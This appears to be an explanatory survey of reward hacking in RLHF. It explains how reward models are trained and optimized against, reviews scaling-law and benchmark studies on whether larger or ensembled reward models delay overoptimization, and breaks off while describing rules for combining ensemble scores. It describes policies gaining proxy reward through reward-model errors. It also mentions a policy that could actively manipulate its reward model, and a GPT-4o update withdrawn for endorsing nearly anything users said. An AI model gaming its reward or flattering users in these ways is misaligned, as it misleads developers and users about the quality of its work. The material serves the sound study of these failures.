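# Larger and ensembled reward models as a defence against reward hacking, and their limits

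## How a learned reward gets exploited, and the two defences

Developers train large language models partly on human judgement, because nobody has a formula for what makes an answer helpful or a summary faithful. Asking a person about every output would cost too much, so they train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an output and returns one number, higher for outputs people would prefer. They then use that number to improve another model, the policy, either by choosing among its samples or by adjusting its parameters, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

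The reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, which is the quality the developers care about. The two match on most ordinary outputs, but a policy trained hard to raise the proxy drifts towards outputs where they differ. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward through the reward model's errors, with no gain in quality. Two common defences are to make the reward model larger and to combine several reward models into an ensemble. How much either can help depends on the kind of error the reward model makes, which in turn depends on how it learns.

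### Learning a score from pairs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the training data usually consists of pairs. Its running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggested checking recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

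The Bradley-Terry formula turns scores into a prediction about such a choice. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of outputs A and B for the same prompt, then

p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a half-trained reward model scores GPT-4's answer 1.5 and the other answer 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives the rater's actual choice, GPT-4's answer, a probability of 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater had chosen "Jacob Zuma" instead, the loss would have been about 1.31. Each training step pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer (0.27 here), so pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently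 contribute little.

The pair doesn't record why the rater preferred GPT-4's answer. That answer was more up to date, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a reward model that scores answers on length alone would fit this label as well as one that scores them on correctness. Only many varied pairs can distinguish between these explanations.

The formula also doesn't fix a zero point for the scores, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction. This is harmless for a single reward model, but the minimum or median of an ensemble's scores is meaningless if each member has a different zero point. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

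In practice the reward model is a pretrained language model whose output layer has been replaced by a scalar head, a small component that produces a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models of this type on about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On news summaries, which were not in the training data, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with human labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). But its errors tended to favour longer summaries. When a human edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher in only 62.6% of cases, while human evaluators preferred it in 76.4%.

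### Two ways of optimizing against the score

Best-of-n, the simpler method, draws n outputs from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, but the selected outputs follow a new distribution. The KL divergence measures how far that distribution has moved from the starting policy. It is the average, over outputs from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the new distribution and its probability under the starting policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

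For best-of-n there is a formula. Rank all possible outputs by score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single random sample has a uniformly distributed percentile, and the best of n samples has the density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best-of-n outputs gives

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

| n | log n | (n−1)/n | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
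| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 therefore moves the distribution by only about four more nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The KL divergence there never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that n draws hardly ever repeat one. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition, but one-word answers may not.

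Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (most often proximal policy optimization, PPO) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score, so that training maximizes

average reward − β · KL(policy, starting policy).

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the initial model. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

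The penalty limits the damage from an error without removing the error. In the exact optimum of this objective, each output's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), up to a common factor. If two outputs have equal true quality and equal starting probability, but the reward model overrates one by 0.5, the optimal policy produces the overrated output about 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 0.5, and about 148 times as often when β = 0.1. Eisenstein and colleagues add that a KL penalty discourages all movement away from the starting policy, including the real improvements developers want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the penalty had about the same effect in their experiments as stopping training early, since true reward at a given distance from the start was no higher with the penalty than without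 it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a comparable result. The same KL divergence therefore reflects different amounts of optimization in the two methods, and comparisons of it make sense only within one method.

### Overoptimization and the valid region

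On a schematic graph of reward against distance from the starting policy, proxy reward and true reward start at the same point. Proxy reward rises throughout, while true reward rises less steeply, flattens, peaks and then falls. Overoptimization is the region past the peak, where proxy reward still rises while true reward falls.

To measure this curve, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties ranging from strong to weak, and asked human labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with what people preferred.

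Measuring curves like this would take a great many human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. This gold reward model labels the training pairs for smaller proxy reward models and later grades the policies optimized against them. The method makes precise curves practical, but it measures only the gap between the proxy and the labels and leaves out the further gap between the labels and what people want.

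That further gap also matters in deployed models. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert recounts how OpenAI released a GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model endorsed nearly anything users told it. Training had included a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its signal overpowered the others during reinforcement learning. The new version did well on offline benchmarks and users preferred it in comparison tests, although some expert testers had reported that it felt off.

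Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy scores well on the proxy reward even on new prompts. He concludes that the problem is measurement, not generalization. This describes the policy fairly but fits the reward model less well, because the reward model often fails to generalize, giving wrong scores to outputs unlike any in its training data.

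The valid region is the set of outputs that the proxy still ranks roughly as the true reward does. It contains most of what the starting policy writes, since otherwise the reward model would have been useless from the start, and it usually extends somewhat beyond the training data. Overoptimization begins when the policy puts enough of its probability on outputs outside this region. Accuracy on held-out pairs gives little information about where the region ends, because those pairs normally come from the same sources as the training pairs and lie well inside it.

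### Noise, and failure outside the data

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the ways a measure breaks down when someone optimizes it. Two of its categories are the most relevant to reward models.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose that the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent random error. Whoever selects the highest proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true reward at a given proxy score is that score multiplied by

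Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)).

With a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, the factor is 0.8, so an output that scores 5 has an expected true reward of 4. The gap between the two grows with the score, but a higher score still means a better output on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that noise of this kind can never make the true reward start to fall, so the falling half of the curve must have another cause.

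One possibility is noise with heavier tails, in which very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Selecting for high scores then picks out outputs with enormous errors before it picks out excellent ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error determines whether heavy optimization of a measure is useless for the true goal or harmful to it. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, loosening a KL penalty lets true reward grow without limit when the error is light-tailed, but when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward even with the penalty while being no better than the starting model.

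The other possibility is extremal Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues think is mainly responsible for the fall in their own curves. Optimization pushes outputs into a range where the relation that held in the training data no longer holds. Their example is answer length. To use invented numbers, the labelled answers might run from 50 to 200 words, with the longer answer nearly always more complete and better. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" fits these labels. If readers' satisfaction peaks at 300 words and then declines, proxy and true reward rise together as the policy moves from 150 words to 300. At 800 words the proxy is higher than ever, but the answer is padded and the true reward has fallen. The labelled answers stop at 200 words, so the training data doesn't show this decline. Gao and colleagues report having seen policies that wrote very long answers where a short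 one would have been preferable.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal effect is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases. A developer can estimate noise from the disagreement and misranked pairs in the data and allow for it, but the data contain no such sign of a wrong extrapolation.

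### What each defence would have to achieve

The first argument for a larger reward model is that it has more capacity, meaning it can represent more complex functions. Capacity is usually measured by parameter count. Stiennon and colleagues blamed their reward model's flaws on limited capacity and on a small, narrow set of comparisons. In their tests, doubling the model's size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8%, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1%.

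Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases of extremal Goodhart, and extra capacity can also help outside the data in only one of them. In the first, the data contain the true pattern but the model is too simple to represent it. In the length example, the benefit of extra words might already be shrinking between 150 and 200 words, and a small model might fit a straight line instead. A larger model could learn the bend and extend it beyond that range. In the second case, the relation changes only beyond the data, as when a wind gauge reads correctly up to its design limit and too low above it. Extra capacity doesn't help there because the data contain no evidence of the change.

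In some artificial tests by Stiennon and colleagues, a larger reward model did better than a smaller one on one comparison and worse on another. The first test appended "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody was asking for advice. The model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the unaltered summary higher only 34.3% of the time, while the one with 6.7 billion did so 74.5% of the time. The second test compared a post's title with the same title written twice. The smaller model scored the single title higher in 84.6% of cases and the larger in only 58.4%. Two models and a handful of contrived comparisons are too few to establish a trend, but they show that not every error shrinks with size. Stronger evidence on the effect of size comes from Gao and colleagues, who fitted curves to reward models of many sizes and interpreted them as showing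 a smooth gain in robustness.

An ensemble instead combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose five models score an off-topic reply at 2.5, −0.5, −0.8, −1.0 and −1.2. A policy trained against the first alone would learn to go off topic. The mean of the five scores is −0.2 and the median is −0.8, so neither would reward going off topic. Which rule works best has to be tested by experiment. Eisenstein and colleagues show a real off-topic reply on which an ensemble helped in this way. They also show a wordy reply that failed to answer the user, where averaging could not help because every model in the ensemble scored it above average.

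Either defence could delay reward hacking or prevent it. With a delay, true reward peaks after more optimization, and preferably at a higher value, but still declines afterwards. This is useful if someone checks true reward often enough to stop near the peak, which can't be found from the proxy alone because the proxy rises both before and after it. With prevention, true reward never declines, however much optimization is applied. It could still lag behind the proxy, since some noise always remains, and it might level off.

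To meet the stronger standard, a larger reward model would have to correctly rank every output the policy can produce, including outputs unlike anything in its finite training set. An ensemble could tolerate mistakes by some members, but enough of them would have to be right about each of those outputs for the combined score to be right. A single type of bad output that most members overrate would defeat the ensemble, because optimization moves the policy towards whatever the combined score overrates.

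## Reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" is the founding study of how reward model size affects overoptimization. Gao and colleagues optimized one policy against reward models of many sizes, the largest about a thousand times as big as the smallest, and tracked true reward as the policy moved away from its starting point. With larger reward models, the policy could be optimized further before true reward fell, and true reward peaked higher, but the fitted curves turn down at every size.

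### A reward that is known in advance

The experiments use the setting of InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI language model that follows written instructions. The policy is a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already trained on human-written demonstrations. The 6-billion-parameter gold reward model comes from the InstructGPT project. The proxies share its architecture and range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller proxies, but these ranked answers barely better than chance and don't appear in the analysis.

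The policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. Each proxy was trained on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons. The other 10,000 were used only to measure validation loss, the training loss computed on pairs the reward model hasn't seen. The policy and data stayed the same throughout, so the differences between the curves come from the proxy's parameter count.

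Gao and colleagues used best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples and reinforcement learning with PPO. They set the KL penalty to zero in the main PPO runs. After the experiments, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

One sample prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy choosing among the policy's answers. From 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). From 100, it picked a reply about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and from 30,000, a reply about a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). The gold score jumps around like this on a single question, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle, so it is a rough stand-in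 for human judgement even on easy questions.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measure distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. If R is the average gain in gold reward, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

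reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a is the rate of improvement from early optimization, and b is the rate at which further optimization reduces that improvement.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, R = a·d − b·d², so the slope is a − 2b·d and the peak lies at

d = a/(2b).

At the peak, the KL divergence is a²/(4b²) and the gain is a²/(4b). The paper's caption for its plot of maximum gold scores gives a/(2b), which is the peak's position, not its height. The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

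For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak lies at

d = exp(a/b − 1).

At the peak, a − b·log d equals b, so the height is b·exp(a/b − 1). The gain returns to zero at d = exp(a/b).

The table works through both formulas with a = 1. The values of b are invented for illustration and are not measurements.

| Method | b | KL at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak | KL where the gain is back to zero |
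|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Best-of-n | 0.125 | 16 | 2 | 64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 403 | 5.0 | 2,981 |

In the best-of-n rows, halving b moves the peak from 4 nats to 16 and doubles its height. By 16 nats, the worse reward model's curve has fallen back to its starting value. The better one's curve also falls after its peak, and returns to its starting value at 64 nats.

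The KL formula for best-of-n gives about 150 samples for 4 nats and about 24 million for 16 nats, so with a good enough reward model, nobody would draw enough samples to see the decline in true reward. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in these experiments, so a long run can move the policy very far from where it started. The point where true reward peaks also depends exponentially on a/b, so a small error in the estimate of b produces a large error in the predicted stopping point.

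The best-of-n curve has passed a stricter test than the reinforcement learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before they ran the experiment with 60,000 samples (about 10 nats), and the curve predicted the new results well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the early part of each run and compared it with the later part, but they had already seen those runs when they chose the form.

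The reinforcement-learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but that version extrapolated much worse. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, although the score rises roughly in proportion to d.

### The effect of size on the coefficients

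For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same coefficient a for all reward model sizes, so only b varies. As the reward model grows, b falls smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly with size.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the gap between the proxy's slope and the coefficient a to noise (regressional Goodhart), and the coefficient b mostly to failure outside the training data (extremal Goodhart). On this reading, a larger reward model mainly extrapolates better, which is what a defence against overoptimization needs.

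It isn't clear how far the trend continues. If b kept falling linearly with the logarithm of proxy size, it would reach zero at some finite size, and the gold reward would then never turn down. The measurements stop at 3 billion parameters, half the size of the gold model, so they can't show whether b approaches zero or levels off above it. The setting may also favour large proxies. The labels come from a GPT-3 network with 6 billion parameters, which a GPT-3 proxy of similar size could in principle copy almost exactly, but there is no guarantee that a proxy could copy human judgement as closely.

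The same formula gives an estimate for a different remedy, which is to collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. Suppose that a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is k times the gain over d/k:

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The peak then lies k times as far out and is k times as high, so two rounds would double the best achievable gain. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it. They expect it to fail when the rounds become very short, and they note that adding rounds does not reduce the noise-related loss in the coefficient a.

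### Data, validation loss and the policy's size

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that threshold, all of them improved with more data. The larger ones generally improved faster, but they didn't cross the threshold much earlier. Gao and colleagues note that this last result contradicts some other internal findings and may be peculiar to their setup.

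Larger datasets also provide more training steps, but the benefit came from the new comparisons, not the extra steps. A model that always gives both answers a 50% chance has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of steps as those four passes, reduced it to 0.655.

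More data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but a and b followed no clean trend with dataset size. Gao and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler hypothesis, that two reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them. They compared gold scores at n = 1,000 across many combinations of size and data, and describe the support for the hypothesis as weak. If it holds, parameters and comparisons are interchangeable, and a developer could improve robustness by adding whichever costs less.

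It would also mean that held-out pairs carry more information about robustness than their usual position, well inside the valid region, would suggest. The proxies here share an architecture, a source of prompts and a labeller, so lower loss may go along with better extrapolation among them, though it doesn't among unrelated reward models.

The size of the policy had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, testing each against a 12-million-parameter proxy and then a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. This would be reassuring for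 developers whose policies grow faster than their reward models, but the evidence comes from only two policy sizes, both small by the standards of 2026.

Gao and colleagues caution that their results may not generalize. They looked at one other environment, in which a model answers questions using web pages, and saw visually similar curves. They used mostly default PPO settings, and other settings might give different trends. They also warn that results from synthetic labels might not transfer to real ones, because reward models are substantially correlated. A proxy that shares the gold model's mistakes looks better in this experiment than it would against human labels.

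They also warn about adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They considered their models too weak to do this, and think the curves may no longer hold once policies can. A policy that recognises which outputs its reward model overrates could produce them directly, and the formulas, which describe a slow drift, would then predict the danger poorly.

### Small models lean on simple features

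Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later offered one reason why small reward models fail sooner. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they studied methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), treats the policy itself as a reward model. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since the start of training. Raising the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's therefore changes the policy directly.

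In one study, researchers trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven settings of the KL constraint. As a substitute for the true reward, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the starting model. With loose constraints, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less, and hardly at all with one of the three methods.

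The reinforcement learning formula fits these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fits about as well as that formula. So the rise and fall also occurs with a different training method, but these data aren't enough to determine the exact shape of the curve.

Rafailov and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in a model's implicit reward could be explained by the length of its answers. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the other two, and it explained more at every size when the KL constraint was tight. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity extrapolates more strongly from simple features such as length. But correcting for length during training did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so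 length can't be the only feature involved.

One limitation of this experiment is that the reward model and policy are the same network, so a larger reward model always comes with a larger policy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence for separate reward models in *WorldPM*. They trained networks with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, and the one with more net votes counts as preferred.

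Very early in training, these models ranked about 82% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. With more data, accuracy stayed about level on the first kind of pair and rose slowly on the second. The correlation between the models' choices and answer length fell with both model size and data. It stayed higher than the same correlation for the human votes, so even the largest models relied on length more than the voters did.

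This result fits the case in which a larger model should do better outside its training data, because the data contain the true pattern and a smaller model is too simple to capture it. Pairs in which the shorter answer wins are evidence against "longer is better", and the larger models learned more from them.

### How much the comparisons can support

A larger reward model still learns people's preferences from a limited number of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for this relation.

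Their theory describes a simplified world. There is a large collection of possible responses, and each has an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses admissible as answers. The dataset contains M comparisons between pairs that somebody chose without knowing the rewards or the later prompts. A policy sees the comparisons and picks an admissible response, and its average KL divergence from a starting policy that ignores rewards may not exceed K. Its expected gain in true reward is then at most

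σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K in the bound is the limit on optimization. For any positive t, the gain can't exceed K/t + tσ²/2, and the t that minimizes this expression gives a bound of σ√(2K). Since d = √K, true reward can rise at most linearly in d, as the best-of-n curve would if b were zero.

With M comparisons, the policy's expected reward can exceed the mean by at most about σ√(2·log(2pM)). The comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. A response that appears in no comparison has an average expected reward, so picking it gains nothing on average. The policy can at best pick the highest-reward response among the roughly 2pM compared ones, and the expected maximum of N independent normal draws is at most σ√(2·log N) above the mean.

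Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to this limit. If p√(2M) is at least 4, there are a set of comparisons, a starting policy and a proxy for which optimization gains at least

c·σ·√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}),

where c is a positive constant. The construction takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair among them, which gives a complete ranking, and the policy then favours the highest-ranked admissible ones. With noisy labels the result still holds, but c depends on how noisy they are. When both the data and the KL budget are large, the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of at most about √2.

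If σ = 1 and p = 1, so that every response is admissible for every prompt, the upper limit with 100,000 comparisons stops rising at about 12 nats, at a gain of 4.9. With a million comparisons, it stops at about 14.5 nats, at a gain of 5.4, so ten times as much data raises the limit by about 9%. In practice, the KL budget should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget gives up some of the gain the data could support, while a larger one doesn't improve the guarantee and risks overoptimization.

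These bounds don't include the size of the reward model, and the upper bound holds however the proxy is fitted. Size could still help in practice. The theory assumes that rewards are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. But real reward models are useful because they generalize from compared answers to new ones, and a large pretrained network has knowledge that didn't come from the comparisons. The fraction p only roughly represents this kind of generalization.

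The theoretical gain also levels off and never falls. In the construction, the proxy scores each response at its expected reward given the data, so a response nobody has compared gets an average score and optimization doesn't push the policy toward it. A trained network may give such a response any score, including a very high one. Scarce data alone would make the gain level off, and the gain would fall only if the proxy extrapolated wrongly.

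The accompanying experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, each proxy chose among n responses, with n up to 8,192, and Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

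For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explains 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The difference between √(log M) and log M is not statistically significant. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fits significantly better than all three alternatives. When the experimenters added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits became slightly worse, and log M fit the smallest proxy best by a small margin.

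The slow growth with data is therefore well supported, but the exact formula is somewhat less so. The experiments select or reweight responses from a fixed pool, with at most about 8 nats of KL divergence for best-of-n, and don't train a policy, so they provide little evidence about the much larger divergences that reinforcement learning can reach.

### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Developers rarely have a gold reward model, so they usually judge reward models by benchmarks, collections of prompts with answers of known relative quality. Larger models do better on these, though unevenly. Wang and colleagues sorted their tests into three groups. On adversarial tests, in which the worse answer is well written but contains an error or misses the question, loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size. On objective tests such as mathematics and coding, the 1.5-billion-parameter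 model did not improve on any test, the 7-billion-parameter model improved weakly on some and got worse on harder ones, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them. Tests of subjective preference showed no such trend, and the two larger models performed about equally.

Flaws in the subjective tests may explain part of their results. Crowdsourced and AI-generated labels favour length and formatting, which the larger models had partly learned to ignore. After a statistical correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model outperformed the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but more training data still brought no improvement.

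The adversarial results come closest to measuring resistance to reward hacking. Wang and colleagues suggest that such vulnerabilities may come from too little training data. But these tests use flawed answers that other people wrote in advance. An optimizer searches for whatever this particular reward model overrates, and may find answers unlike any in the test set. The gains were also fragile. On a test that inserts factual errors into chat answers, accuracy was around 90% after training on StackExchange, but the 72-billion-parameter model scored between 79% and 85% after further training on ordinary preference datasets.

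Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used a harder format in *RewardBench 2*, in which the reward model must usually pick the one correct answer out of four. Larger reward models did better overall, which they attributed to stronger base models. Their released reward models built on Llama 3.1 averaged 76.1 with 70 billion parameters and 72.8 with 8 billion, but the smaller one scored higher in three of the six subject areas. In mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat their 70-billion-parameter reward models. The highest average, 84.1, came from another developer's 8-billion-parameter reward model. The choice of base model and training data can therefore matter more than a ninefold difference in size.

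Whether a better score leads to a better policy depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The benchmark score predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. When Wang and colleagues had their reward models choose among 256 answers, the 72-billion-parameter model clearly beat the 7-billion-parameter one on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests graded by an AI judge. On AlpacaEval, which also uses an AI judge, a difference appeared only after correcting for answer length. By the KL formula, choosing among 16 answers moves the policy by at most 1.8 nats and choosing among 256 by at most 4.5. Both are mild forms of optimization, and the selected answers are still ones the original policy might well have written.

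The connection is much weaker for reinforcement learning. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with PPO against each of 17 reward models. The reward models that scored worst on the benchmark produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results, close to the 60.3 that the same starting model reached with DPO.

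RewardBench 2 found that a reward model's compatibility with the policy could matter more than its accuracy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of base models than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, even if it scored near the top of the benchmark. The paper recommends applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself. The finding also limits the equal-loss hypothesis of Gao and colleagues, since equally accurate reward models from different families aren't interchangeable.

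Wang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter policy with two reward models. The reward model first trained on the StackExchange pairs produced better policies, raising scores from 56.6 to 64.5 on an in-house coding test and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing. Both reward models had 72 billion parameters, so the comparison shows the value of additional preference data but does not test the effect of size.

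Neither project measured how long a larger reward model postpones the decline. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which is close to the peak by construction. If policies trained against two reward models reached the same peak but one then deteriorated much faster, their reported results would look the same.

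## Five fine-tuned copies of one reward model

A larger reward model usually needs a larger pretrained network, and pretraining is expensive. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested a cheaper defence, fine-tuning the same pretrained network several times and combining the copies' scores. They repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five. Two cautious ways of combining the scores prevented overoptimization in best-of-n and, with a small KL penalty, in reinforcement learning. This was the strongest early evidence for ensembles, but it came from small models and simulated labels, and later work with human labels was less favourable.

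### Copies that differ only in their seed

The policy is a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a suite of openly available language models. The reward models are also Pythia models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The instructions and the gold reward model come from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback. The gold model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences.

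The gold model labelled pairs of the policy's answers to 46,000 instructions. Coste and colleagues made two versions of this training set, one with clean labels and one with 25% of the labels reversed. Gao and colleagues had used only clean labels, but human annotators typically agree with one another on 60% to 75% of comparisons.

Each ensemble had five members, all trained with the same settings for five passes over the same comparisons. Only the random seed differed, which changed the initial values of the scalar head and the order of the comparisons. An ensemble whose members share one pretrained network and differ only in fine-tuning is called a fine-tune ensemble. Giving each member its own part of the data would have made the members more different, but Coste and colleagues decided against this because less data makes each member worse.

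Even a change of random seed can visibly alter a reward model's scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten identically configured reward models on one dataset and found that their scores for the same correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. Some of that spread may be harmless, since the scores have no fixed zero point.

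The individual members in the Pythia experiment provide more direct evidence. Among the 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize in best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. A developer therefore couldn't have picked out the robust copy by its validation loss. This also counts against Gao and colleagues' hypothesis that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, although the losses here did differ slightly.

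### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, r_k of k members into one reward:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance penalty = mean − λ · variance.

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the coefficient λ sets how much disagreement lowers the reward. The paper calls the second rule worst-case optimization and the third uncertainty-weighted optimization. Both are conservative because they give an output a reward below its mean score when the members disagree about it.

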